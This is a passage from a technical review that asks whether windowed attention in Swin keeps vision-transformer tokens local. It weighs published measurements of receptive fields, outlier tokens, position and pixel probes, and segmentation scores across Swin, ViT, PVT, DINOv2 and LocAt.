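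Still, the same counting of routes shows how weak a theoretical connection in Swin can be. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over its window, and consider a token in the top left corner at the start of stage 3. After a regular, a shifted and a regular block, it can draw on the bottom right quarter of the image. Without residual connections, that quarter supplies only 6% of the total weight. If the old token and the attention output have equal weight in each block, the figure falls to 1.5%, so the corner token would still be local in practice. However, a trained network doesn't have to spread its attention evenly, and the global attention in stage 4 can remove this locality in a single step.

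### What the measurements show

In *FFNet*, Yun, Lee and Ro (2024) measured effective receptive fields in several trained models. They enlarged 50 ImageNet images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and computed how much each pixel contributed to the central point of the last layer's output. They then found the smallest rectangle containing a given share of the total contribution. The table gives the area of that rectangle as a percentage of the image. DeiT-B has essentially the same design as the plain Base model, ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, and FFNet-3 is their own convolutional design.

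| Model | 20% of the contribution | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1.0% | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.2% | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| DeiT-B | 3.7% | 24.5% | 98.3% |
| FFNet-3 | 15.5% | 40.9% | 98.6% |

Swin's effective field is clearly the smallest. Half of the influence on its central token comes from 3.6% of the image, about a seventh of the area for DeiT. In theory, every final token in Swin-B can draw on the whole image even at this size, so the effective field is much smaller than the theoretical one. This is the best evidence here that windows keep tokens local.

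The 3.6% figure comes from images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, the grid in stage 4 is 32 by 32, and one window covers just under 5% of the image. The rectangle that holds half of the contribution is a little smaller than one such window. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classification, one window covers the whole image. Attention in stage 4 is then global, so the 3.6% can't be applied to that setting.

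FFNet-3 is also a problem for premise 2. It has no attention, and its main filters are 7 by 7, the same size as Swin's windows, yet its effective field is larger than that of DeiT, which has global attention in every layer. Restricting the range of a single step is evidently not enough to keep the final representation local. Other details of the architecture, and what the network learns, can outweigh that restriction. Yun and colleagues chose the measurement and present the wide field as an advantage of their model, but bias seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

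*Building Vision Models upon Heat Conduction* (2024) also describes Swin's effective receptive field as local and DeiT's as global. It bases this on images of the fields from an earlier project, VMamba, so it adds little independent support.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their maps of plain vision transformers, most of the influence on the central token comes from its own patch, and nearby patches contribute more than distant ones. They describe Swin's receptive field as wider than the plain model's and attribute this to patch merging and shifted windows, which exchange information between neighbours.

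Both findings could be right if contributions in a plain transformer peak sharply at the patch itself and are faint across the rest of the image, while those in Swin are spread broadly nearby and absent far away. That would explain why DeiT needs almost the entire image to account for 99% of the contribution, but not how much it needs for 20%. If the central patch dominated in DeiT, a tiny rectangle would be enough to reach 20%, since one patch of 16 by 16 pixels is about 0.02% of an image of this size. Yun and colleagues found that it took 3.7% of the image.

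The difference in resolution is a more likely explanation. Most of the plain models in Kim and colleagues' study are the standard versions for 224-pixel images, and enlarging an image to 1,024 pixels gives DeiT a grid of 64 by 64 patches instead of the usual 14 by 14. Its position embeddings then have to be stretched, which may well distort how it represents distance. Token size also matters, because a final Swin token covers four times the area of a 16-pixel patch, so its field would look wider even if neither model mixed information between tokens.

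Kim and colleagues' method also has a technical weakness. They summarise the central token by the average of its entries and ask which pixels change that average. But the token has just gone through layer normalisation, which sets the average to zero before applying a learned scale and offset to each entry. The remaining average reflects differences between the learned scales and may be a poor guide to the token as a whole. I would not put much weight on their comparison of Swin with the plain model, which they make by eye.

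Windows visibly shape the effective field. *TransNeXt* (2023) maps the effective fields of eight models at each of four stages and reports distinct blocky patterns in Swin, which it attributes to how the model mixes tokens. Swin-T's field also kept a similar shape on ordinary photographs, sketches, corrupted images and images chosen to fool classifiers, while TransNeXt's own field changed a good deal between them. So where a Swin token gets its information seems to depend more on the window layout than on the image content. That makes the field predictable, which helps somewhat with traceability, but a blocky field follows the window borders rather than the outline of an object.

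These measurements all use derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes to the pixels. *Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) proposes a measure based on larger changes, because mixing between positions makes it harder to say what an intermediate token means. The measure adds a random vector of fixed length to one token and checks whether a chosen other token changes by more than a set threshold. The size of the field is the average distance to the nearest token that doesn't cause such a change. This is closer to the kind of intervention that can establish what a model relies on. However, the measure would count a token as local even if it ignored its neighbours and drew on one distant patch.

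### Which layers stay local when they have a choice

ConViT can learn its own attention range, using gates that balance position against content. Its early layers generally kept more of their positional attention than its deeper ones. But the last two of the standard model's 12 layers have no gates and use ordinary global attention, so the gates provide no evidence about the layers where the locality of tokens is most in doubt.

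Kim and colleagues later tested all 12 layers. They trained plain vision transformers with a learned relative position bias, like Swin's but over the whole image, and used $R^2$ to measure how closely each layer's bias fit a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the token. A good fit means that the layer favours nearby patches. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 if the curve explains nothing.

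| Layer | Small model | Medium model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.853 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.878 | 0.896 |
| 11 | 0.231 | 0.359 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

In all three models, nearly all of the first ten layers fit with an $R^2$ above 0.7, and the pattern disappears in later layers. The models also learn this preference, since the bias showed no relation to distance before training. When Kim and colleagues replaced the trained position information with random values, nearby patches lost their extra influence on the central token.

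The bias is only one part of the attention score, and the fit describes its shape but not its strength. The curves are also broad, with a standard deviation of roughly four to seven patches on a grid 14 patches wide. A layer could therefore have a bell-shaped bias and still attend mostly to distant patches because of their content. Raghu and colleagues measured the attention weights directly and found heads with a global range in the early layers of plain models. The last two layers are easier to interpret because, whatever they attend to, their positional bias does not favour nearby patches.

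These are also the two layers in which a Swin-T at 224 pixels has global attention. Swin restricts attention most tightly in its first four blocks, at a depth where plain transformers already tend to attend to nearby patches and where, according to Ghiasi and colleagues, their tokens are still local. It removes the restriction at the end, where a plain transformer's tokens are most likely to lose their local content. Swin's design therefore can't support premise 2 at this resolution. Its final tokens may still be local, because of the weights it learns or because merging makes each token cover a larger area, but that has to be measured on the tokens themselves. To prevent mixing by design, a model would have to keep its windows separate in the deep layers, as the Swin without shifts does until its last merge.

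## Do deep tokens still describe their own patch?

Measurements so far suggest that how well a deep token describes its own patch depends more on the training objective and how the model reads out the class than on the reach of attention. Most come from plain vision transformers. A 2026 study also covers Swin and PVT, but differences between the models make its scores hard to compare.

### How closely a final token resembles its patch

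Raghu and colleagues compared final tokens with raw image patches using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take the token in the fifth row and fifth column of the grid. For every pair of images in a large sample, one computes the dot product of their two tokens at that position. The results form a table $K$ of how alike the images are according to that token. The raw pixels of one input patch give a second table, $L$. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

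$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products. CKA is close to 1 if images with similar pixels in that patch also have similar tokens.

Repeating this for every patch shows which part of the image a token resembles most. In the plain model, interior tokens still matched their own patch, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. In a ResNet, the similarity was spread over a broad area, so local operations produced representations that weren't local, as in FFNet-3.

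Global average pooling, which ResNets use to classify, also weakened the match between tokens and their patches in Raghu and colleagues' pooled vision transformer. That model had the same training settings as the [CLS] version except for the learning rate. Both versions use global attention, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing Swin with a plain model.

They also trained classifiers to predict the image's class from a single final token, using ten labelled images per class. In the pooled model, one token did about as well as the average of all tokens. In the [CLS] model, single patch tokens did poorly, as expected if they had stayed local.

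Skip connections help explain how tokens can stay local even when every head in the highest layers attends across the whole image. For each attention and MLP step, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through the skip connection by the length of the vector the step added. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, these steps added a lot to the patch tokens and little to the [CLS] token. This pattern reversed in the second half, where the patch tokens passed through with relatively little change. When they trained models without the skip connections in one middle block, the representations before and after that block had little in common.

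CKA ranks patches by their similarity to a token, but it doesn't measure how much information about a patch a probe could recover from that token. A token could be more similar to its own patch than to any other and still retain little information about it.

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest why the loss might come so late. In their model, the [CLS] token gathers most of its global information in the last layer. That layer processes the patch tokens in the same way, so it seems to spread global information to them too. Ghiasi and colleagues could classify images from single patch tokens in the last layer, which conflicts with the poor single-token scores that Raghu and colleagues found. The first group used an existing classifier, while the second trained new ones on few examples. They also used different models, and it isn't clear which difference matters. If Ghiasi and colleagues are right,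 one could avoid much of the loss by reading the tokens one layer earlier, without restricting attention.

### Outlier tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of patch information that affects only a small share of tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. The lengths formed two clusters, so the researchers chose a cut-off between them by hand. These outlier tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

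A linear probe found the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. On average, it was off by 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. The error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for outliers. This gap probably understates how much pixel information outliers lose, because they tend to appear in uniform patches, which should be the easiest to reconstruct.

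Outlier tokens were better than ordinary ones for identifying what the whole image showed. A linear classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one outlier token, but only 17.1% of the time from one ordinary token. For makes of car, the scores were 85.2% and 10.8%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0% for outliers and 65.8% for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models store information about the whole image in the tokens of uninformative patches.

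Only about one token in 40 is an outlier, which matters for premise 1. Adding registers, extra tokens that take over the outliers' storage role, removed the outliers and barely changed the other patch tokens. The position probe scored 65.8% on those tokens, compared with 66.3% on ordinary tokens in the same kind of model without registers. Whatever produces outliers therefore does little harm to the remaining tokens.

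*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) tracked the largest patch-token norm after each attention and MLP step in 1,000 images and found that outliers emerge after the MLPs, not after attention. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons were consistently much more active for outlier patches than for others. Attention still has to supply the global content, because an MLP works on one token at a time. But windowed attention doesn't change the MLPs, so there is no obvious reason why it would stop a few tokens from developing very large norms.

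### The same probes on Swin and PVT

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeats these tests on a wider range of models, including small ones, in which *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also found outliers. It runs the probes on four plain models and two hierarchical ones. Of the plain models, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-G learned from unlabelled images, OpenCLIP-B from captioned images, and DeiT3-M from ImageNet labels. The hierarchical models, PVT-b2 and Swin-S (Swin version 2), also learned from ImageNet labels.

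The paper counts the longest 2% of each model's tokens as outliers, rather than choosing a cut-off by eye. This treats all models alike, but it produces "outliers" even in models with no separate group of long tokens. DINOv2-S, for example, shows no clear artefacts, so its outliers are just the longest of its ordinary tokens.

The paper's maps of token length are better evidence that Swin has unusual tokens. Long tokens in Swin cluster on coherent regions of the image, whereas in plain models they tend to be isolated spots. The finding may also depend on the version of Swin. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) reports that in larger models of the original design, activations grow in the deeper layers and differ by up to 10,000-fold between layers. The second version was a response to such problems, so its token lengths may not be typical of the first.

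### Position on a common scale

The table gives average errors as shares of the image's width so that models with different grids can be compared. The paper reports that always guessing the centre gives an error of 14.15 tokens for DINOv2 and 3.04 for Swin, which match grids 37 and 8 tokens wide. The grids of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP are 14 tokens wide, and PVT's is 7. On all these grids, a centre guess is off by about 38% of the width.

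| Model | Grid | Random guess correct | Ordinary tokens correct | Outliers correct | Average error, ordinary | Average error, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 37 × 37 | 0.07% | 45.48% | 7.60% | 2% | 20% |
| DINOv2-S | 37 × 37 | 0.07% | 28.05% | 19.18% | 3% | 3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 14 × 14 | 0.5% | 6.76% | 8.19% | 28% | 46% |
| DeiT3-M | 14 × 14 | 0.5% | 7.53% | 7.05% | 31% | 28% |
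| Swin-S | 8 × 8 | 1.6% | 19.44% | 13.38% | 33% | 32% |
| PVT-b2 | 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 37.84% | 100.00% | 17% | 0% |

Swin's design brings no visible advantage on this test. The fairest comparison is with DeiT3-M, since both learned from ImageNet labels. Swin scores 19.44% to DeiT3-M's 7.53%, but its grid has only a third as many positions, which makes a random guess more likely to be right. Swin's score is 12 times chance, and DeiT3-M's is 15 times. Swin's average error is 2.67 tokens, not much below the 3.04 from always guessing the centre, and as a share of the image's width it is slightly larger than DeiT3-M's.

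In a plain model, the probe checks whether the position embedding has survived. Swin has no such embedding, so a low score may mean that Swin never had the information rather than that it lost it.

DINOv2-G is far ahead of all the other models on ordinary tokens, although every layer has global attention. On average, the probe places these tokens within 2% of the image's width. The paper credits a training task called iBOT, in which the model predicts the content of hidden patches. This is plausible because the task requires tokens to contain local detail. But DINOv2 also trained on 142 million images, far more than the ImageNet models, and it uses a finer grid. Training DINOv2 without iBOT and running the same probe would show how much the task contributes. The result already shows that global attention doesn't force tokens to lose their position.

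DeiT3-M shows that such a loss can still happen. Its ordinary tokens reveal little about their position, so the problem isn't limited to outliers. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold for some plain models but not others. However, the probes use only the final layer, and if Ghiasi and colleagues are right, DeiT3-M's tokens might reveal much more about their position one layer earlier.

The evidence that outliers lose information about their position is weaker than the paper suggests. The loss is large only in DINOv2-G. In OpenCLIP-B, which the paper counts as another example, the probe predicted position correctly slightly more often for outliers than for ordinary tokens, but its average error for outliers was 46% of the image's width, worse than always guessing the centre. The paper also seems to train one probe on all tokens, about 98% of which are ordinary, and then score the two groups separately.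 If outliers encode position differently, this probe would predict their positions poorly even if the information is there.

### Why PVT gets a perfect score

The paper's appendix attributes PVT's high position scores to its convolutions. PVT-b2 uses them to cut the image into overlapping patches and to merge tokens between stages, and each MLP contains a 3 by 3 convolution. According to the appendix, these convolutions preserve the spatial layout throughout the network.

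This explanation is incomplete. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. Information about absolute position must come from elsewhere, probably the edges. *PVT v2* (2021), which introduced this version of the model, replaces the fixed position embeddings with zero padding, a border of zeros around the grid. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that zero padding makes convolutional networks encode absolute position, and that networks without padding don't encode it. In an earlier experiment in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), removing the padding from VGG16, a convolutional network, made it much worse at predicting position.

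Padding can explain why the probe does fairly well on PVT's ordinary tokens, but not why it scores 100.00% on outliers. More likely, the outliers nearly always occur in the same place. The score allows at most two errors among the roughly 49,000 outliers from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and a linear probe is unlikely to do that well on tokens scattered across the grid. The appendix varies the cut-off from the longest 50% of tokens to the longest 2% and reports that longer tokens contain more positional information, but a fixed location would produce the same trend. Counting where PVT's outliers occur would show whether they share a location.

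### Recovering the pixels

Pixel reconstruction should be a fairer test of Swin, since it doesn't depend on a position label. Swin's raw error for ordinary tokens is much higher than DeiT3-M's, at 3,945 compared with 801, but a final Swin token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the probe has to predict 3,072 colour values instead of 768.

How much this matters depends on whether the paper sums or averages the squared errors of all these values, which it doesn't state. A sum seems more likely. The paper reports an error of 337.20 for ordinary tokens in DINOv2-G, almost exactly the square of the 18.38 that Darcet and colleagues report for the same model. They call their figure an L2 error, which normally means the length of the whole error vector, so its square would be the sum over all values. The table shows each error divided by the number of values, on the assumption that the paper reports sums.

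| Model | Values per token | Error, ordinary | Error, outliers | Per value, ordinary | Per value, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 588 | 337 | 926 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| DINOv2-S | 588 | 383 | 522 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 768 | 573 | 984 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| DeiT3-M | 768 | 801 | 1,506 | 1.04 | 1.96 |
| PVT-b2 | 3,072 | 3,826 | 5,132 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Swin-S | 3,072 | 3,945 | 3,687 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

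On this reading, Swin's ordinary tokens are 23% worse than DeiT3-M's. If the paper averages the errors instead, Swin's tokens are almost five times as bad. Either way, Swin does not retain pixels better than the plain models.

Merging may explain some of Swin's deficit but probably not its whole error, because natural images are smooth enough that a token's 768 numbers could still capture most of the detail in its square. DINOv2 has an advantage because each of its tokens covers only 1/1,369 of the image, and such a small piece usually contains little variation. The paper gives no simple baseline, such as the error from always predicting the average colour, so it's hard to say how good any of these scores are in absolute terms.

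In all four plain models, outlier tokens are worse for reconstruction than ordinary tokens, but in Swin their error is about 7% lower than that of ordinary tokens. The paper infers that windowed attention concentrates fine detail in a few tokens and spreads positional information more evenly. A small difference in one trained model is weak evidence for this. High-norm tokens in Swin cluster on coherent regions, which may simply be easier to reconstruct.

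### How much one token reveals about the whole image

The paper also trained linear classifiers to predict the image's class, using images with at least one outlier. Each classifier received a representation of the whole image (the [CLS] token or the average of all tokens), one random ordinary token, or one random outlier.

| Model | Whole image | One ordinary token | One outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
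| DINOv2-G | 81.56% | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.81% | 55.61% | 57.00% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.77% | 59.22% | 69.48% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.08% | 69.18% | 78.96% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.89% | 69.29% | 63.54% |
| Swin-S | 82.01% | 74.12% | 76.16% |

A single ordinary token from Swin predicts the class better than one from any other model here, and nearly as well as all of Swin's tokens together. This is the opposite of what premise 2 implies. A token can contain global information and still retain its own pixels and position, but Swin's tokens also do poorly on tests of both. Swin's outlier tokens add little because its ordinary tokens already contain most of the same global information.

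Two features of Swin could account for this. First, it classifies by global average pooling, which made tokens less local in Raghu and colleagues' experiment even without any change to attention. Second, its last stage has global attention, as in the 224-pixel models, because *Swin Transformer V2* pairs 256-pixel images with windows of 8 by 8 tokens, which cover the whole of the last grid. The probes therefore use tokens that have just been through global attention. Their poor scores are evidence against using Swin to keep tokens local, but they don't show whether tokens would stay local if the last stage also used local windows.

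An earlier experiment, in *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021), has a similar problem. It tested whether tokens remain distinctive enough to match the same region in an image and a mirrored copy with altered colours. For each final token in one version, the researchers found the most similar token in the other and checked whether it came from the same region. The matches were correct 95% of the time for a plain model trained without labels, but only 66% for a hierarchical model with restricted attention.

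Mirroring moves almost every region to a new position, so the model can't find the match by position alone. The hierarchical model also has fewer tokens to choose from (typically 49 instead of 196), which should make matching easier. Li and colleagues blame the merging steps, which they think weaken the detail that skip connections would otherwise carry to the top. But the plain model used a [CLS] token during training, while the hierarchical model used the average of its tokens, so pooling could again be responsible. To address the problem, Li and colleagues added a training task that rewards the model for matching regions across views, without changing the architecture.

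All of these comparisons change something besides the range of attention. To test premise 2 properly, one would train the same plain model twice, with the same grid, training objective and [CLS] token, but with windows in the deep layers of one version. Comparing the two versions with the position and pixel probes would show what the windows contribute. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, came close to this when they replaced global attention with windows in a small vision transformer. However, they measured spatial alignment, by checking whether the patch most similar to the image's global representation lies on the main object.

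## Do deep tokens say what lies at their position?

Windowed attention does not consistently make tokens better at representing the object or surface at their position. Among models of similar size, a plain transformer with better position encoding does about as well as Swin. How a model reads out the class also affects its patch tokens, sometimes more than how far its attention reaches.

### Windows in a plain transformer

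The window experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of windows, because it left the rest of their small vision transformer unchanged. Their measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of images in which the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lies inside the box around the main object.

| Layers with windows | Point-in-Box | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 72.3% |
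| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 52.1% | 71.7% |
| All | 59.8% | 63.9% |

With windows in every layer, the most similar patch landed on the object in about ten more images per hundred, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points. This supports premise 2, though Point-in-Box is a narrow measure. It uses only one patch per image, so a token on the grass could represent "grass" well or badly without affecting the score. Larger patches also raise the score, even when attention stays global. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a Base model's patches from 16 to 28 pixels, Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%.

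The Point-in-Box score can rise while segmentation gets worse. In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) measured both at different depths of a small transformer trained without labels. Shallow layers scored higher than deep ones, but their tokens were much worse for segmentation. A shallow token may have stayed local without yet representing what its patch shows. So we can't infer from Shi and colleagues' result that windows would improve segmentation.

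They do provide good evidence that global content reaches the wrong tokens in a plain model. In a standard ViT-B/16, the tokens most similar to [CLS] were mostly on the background. Removing the half of the input patches whose tokens were most similar to [CLS] barely affected accuracy, while removing the 70% whose tokens were least similar reduced it by up to 60%.

### A learned preference for nearby patches

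*Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* proposes a milder change than windows, called LocAt. Its first part is the bonus for nearby patches. For a token $p$ attending to a patch $t$, the attention score becomes

$$\frac{q_p\cdot k_t}{\sqrt d}+\alpha_p G_{pt},\qquad G_{pt}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{r_{pt}^2}{\sigma_{p,1}^2}+\frac{c_{pt}^2}{\sigma_{p,2}^2}\right]\right)$$

$r_{pt}$ and $c_{pt}$ are the numbers of rows and columns between the two patches. $G_{pt}$ is a Gaussian that equals 1 at the token's own position and falls towards 0 with distance. The network computes the strength $\alpha_p$ and the two widths $\sigma_{p,1}$ and $\sigma_{p,2}$ from the token's query, so they can differ between tokens and layers. The [CLS] token has no position, so no bonus applies to attention to or from it.

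Suppose a token has a strength of 2 and a width of two patches in both directions. For the next patch in the same row, $G$ is exp(−1/8) = 0.88, so the bonus is 1.76. For a patch six columns away, $G$ is exp(−36/8) = 0.011, so the bonus is 0.02. If both patches match the token's query equally well, the near one gets exp(1.74) ≈ 5.7 times as much attention. The two receive equal attention if the distant patch's content score is 1.74 higher.

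The preference is weaker than it may seem from the ratio of 5.7, because distant patches far outnumber near ones. If all the content scores are equal on a 14 by 14 grid, a token near the middle gives about 17% of its attention to itself and its eight neighbours, compared with 4.6% without the bonus.

### A training signal for patch tokens

LocAt also changes how the model reads out the class. In a standard [CLS] model, the final patch tokens don't affect the prediction, so training has no direct reason to make them useful. LocAt adds one more attention step before the classifier, without any learned matrices:

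$$x^{+}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{xx^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)x$$

$x$ contains all the final tokens, including [CLS]. The model splits each token's vector into several heads, and $d$ is the length of each piece. Each token serves as its own query, key and value. The classifier reads the [CLS] row of the result, which is a weighted average of all the tokens. If the scaled match with [CLS] is 1 for a bird patch and 0 for a sky patch, the bird patch gets $e$, or about 2.7, times as much weight. Because the patch tokens contribute to this average, training can influence them, and by different amounts.

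This step doesn't guarantee that the object gets the most weight, because a background token that already resembles [CLS] would also get a large weight. Shi and colleagues found many such tokens in a standard model.

The step also lets training adjust the bonus in the last layer. That bonus affects only the patch tokens, so without the new readout it couldn't influence the prediction.

### Similarity from layer to layer

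The researchers tracked patch tokens across the layers of a Base model with and without LocAt. In the plain model, the tokens became steadily more similar to [CLS] with depth, and this similarity peaked in the last layers. With LocAt, the similarity stayed substantially lower, and from about the third layer on, neighbouring tokens resembled each other more than in the plain model.

Neither measure is enough by itself to show that tokens describe the regions they lie in. Neighbouring tokens also look alike when every token holds the same summary of the image, and random, unrelated tokens also differ from [CLS]. LocAt's tokens resemble their neighbours without all resembling [CLS], as expected if they describe their own regions. But blurring the tokens could produce the same pattern, and LocAt's bonus encourages tokens to blend with their neighbours. A segmentation test is needed to tell whether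 the tokens have become more informative.

In the plain model, at least, patch tokens move steadily towards the global representation over many layers. This also makes it less likely that reading the tokens one layer earlier would avoid most of the loss, as Ghiasi and colleagues' results suggested it might.

### Frozen segmentation and retrieval

For the main comparison, the researchers trained the models on ImageNet at 224 pixels and ran both tests of spatial alignment (frozen segmentation and dense nearest-neighbour retrieval). The table gives the mean IoU for the Base models, which all have 86 to 88 million parameters.

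| Model | ADE20K | PASCAL Context | COCO Stuff | Retrieval, PASCAL VOC | Retrieval, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 28.40% | 43.10% | 30.43% | 55.8% | 19.5% |
| RoPE-ViT | 31.38% | 48.83% | 34.35% | 61.0% | 22.4% |
| Swin | 31.90% | 40.11% | 33.60% | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| ViT with LocAt | 32.64% | 45.35% | 33.62% | 58.7% | 21.5% |

Swin's windowed attention gives it no consistent lead over models with global attention. Swin beats the plain ViT by 3.5 points on ADE20K segmentation but trails it by 3 on PASCAL Context. RoPE-ViT is a plain transformer with global attention that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so how well they match depends on how far apart they are. It trails Swin by half a point on ADE20K but leads by almost nine on PASCAL Context. In retrieval, Swin beats the plain ViT on both datasets, while RoPE-ViT beats Swin on one and loses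 on the other.

Even Swin's lead over the plain ViT may have little to do with windows. Swin uses a relative position bias, and how a model encodes position makes a large difference in these tests. Removing the position embeddings from the plain Base model lowered its ADE20K score by 3.8 points, which is more than Swin's lead over that model. Swin also merges tokens and classifies by average pooling, and these differences might contribute too.

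The change in image size complicates the comparison further. The ADE20K images are 512 pixels wide, which gives Swin's last stage a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. If the windows keep their usual width of seven tokens, a full window covers only 19% of that grid, so the last stage is more restricted than in training, when its attention was global. This grid is also coarser than the plain model's 32 by 32, which puts Swin at a disadvantage if the segmentation classifier reads only the last stage.

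The Tiny models are a poor basis for comparing architectures because they differ in size. Swin Tiny has 28 million parameters and uses about 3.6 times as much computation as the Tiny ViT and RoPE-ViT, which have 6 million parameters each. Swin leads the Tiny ViT by 8.3 points on ADE20K segmentation, but much of that may be due to its size. Despite being smaller, RoPE-ViT beats Swin in PASCAL VOC retrieval (50.7% to 45.2%) and almost equals it on ADE20K (16.0% to 16.1%).

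### Other comparisons of plain, windowed and hybrid models

*Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* also runs the same segmentation test on several existing models. ConViT, which can learn how local its attention should be, scored 23.08% on ADE20K and 44.82% on PASCAL Context. It was worse than the plain ViT on ADE20K and better on PASCAL Context, the reverse of Swin's result. Conformer, a hybrid with parallel convolution and attention branches, scored below the plain ViT on both datasets, with 22.11% and 40.03%. GCViT, which combines windows with global information, scored above it on both, with 30.91% and 44.71%. The researchers took these models from public checkpoints instead of training them alike, so the scores don't isolate the effect of architecture.

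*LUMA* (Nauen, Billimoria and colleagues, 2026) matched the training much more closely. It attached the same segmentation component to 20 models, all pretrained with the same supervised method on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Swin segmented almost as well as the plain vision transformer, and differences among the best plain, windowed and hybrid models were generally small. Several models with convolutions, including ResNet-50 and the hybrid CoaT, segmented worse at 224 pixels than their ImageNet accuracy would predict.

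Nauen and colleagues then continued training the whole model on segmentation. This could have improved poor patch tokens, so the small differences in score don't imply that the tokens were equally good beforehand. From repeated runs, they also estimate that two runs of the same model differ by more than 1.4 points on ADE20K only about 5% of the time. If the frozen models vary as much, the half-point gap between Swin and RoPE-ViT on that dataset could easily be due to chance.

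The pretraining method mattered more than the architecture. The same large plain transformer scored 49.6% on ADE20K after supervised pretraining and 58.4% after DINOv2's self-supervised pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 55.9% even with the model frozen and only a linear classifier trained on its patch tokens. The DINO models were also trained on different data from the supervised ones, so the training objective alone doesn't explain the gap.

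Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, even when all the models are frozen. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) appends the [CLS] token to every patch token before segmentation, which gives the classifier global information that the patch tokens may lack. In Su's experiments, adding [CLS] consistently improved segmentation and offset much of the decline in the last layers. A test that includes [CLS] may therefore miss a decline that would show up with patch tokens alone.

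### Separating the bonus from the readout

The LocAt paper also compares versions trained with only one of its two changes against a version that replaces [CLS] with average pooling and changes nothing else. The table gives ADE20K scores for the frozen models.

| Model | Tiny | Change | Base | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 17.30% | | 28.40% | |
| Gaussian bonus only | 18.98% | +1.68 | 30.26% | +1.86 |
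| New readout only | 21.60% | +4.30 | 29.89% | +1.49 |
| Both (LocAt) | 23.47% | +6.17 | 32.64% | +4.24 |
| Average pooling | 19.65% | +2.35 | 27.99% | −0.41 |

In the Tiny model, the readout accounts for most of the gain, although it doesn't restrict attention. In the Base model, the two changes help about equally, and together they add 0.9 points more than the sum of their separate gains. This may be because the readout allows training to adjust the bonus in the last layer, but a difference this small could also be chance.

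The choice of bonus matters. The researchers replaced the Gaussian with two other curves that favour nearby patches and kept the rest of LocAt unchanged. The Base model scored 29.74% on ADE20K with a bonus that fell exponentially with distance, and 28.42% with one that fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance. Neither improved on the 29.89% from the readout alone, so a preference for nearby patches doesn't reliably improve spatial alignment. The Gaussian's advantage would be more convincing if repeated runs confirmed it.

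LocAt improved Swin by only about one point on ADE20K and did not improve GCViT. According to the paper, windows already impose locality, so the bonus has little effect. But Swin Base gained 5.2 points in PASCAL VOC retrieval, more than the plain Base model. If the bonus had little effect there, the gain probably came from the change in readout, which would mean that Swin's usual readout makes its tokens less well aligned than they could be.

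### Average pooling and the background

Swin's usual readout is global average pooling. With $N$ final tokens $x_i$ and a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ for class $c$, the class score and its derivative are

$$z_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_c\cdot x_i+b_c,\qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}=\frac{w_c}{N}$$

With average pooling, the derivative is the same for every token, so in a picture of a bird, training pushes the sky tokens towards "bird" just as strongly as the tokens on the bird. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* therefore considers average pooling a bad choice for segmentation.

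The argument overlooks whether a sky token receives information about the bird in the image. If it receives information only from its own patch, training pushes it towards "bird" in one image and "aeroplane" in the next, and these pushes largely cancel out. The model can assign the right class to the sky tokens in each image only if information about the object reaches them. Average pooling is therefore likely to do more damage when tokens can exchange information over long distances. Windowed attention could limit the damage if it kept the sky separate from the bird up to the last layer.

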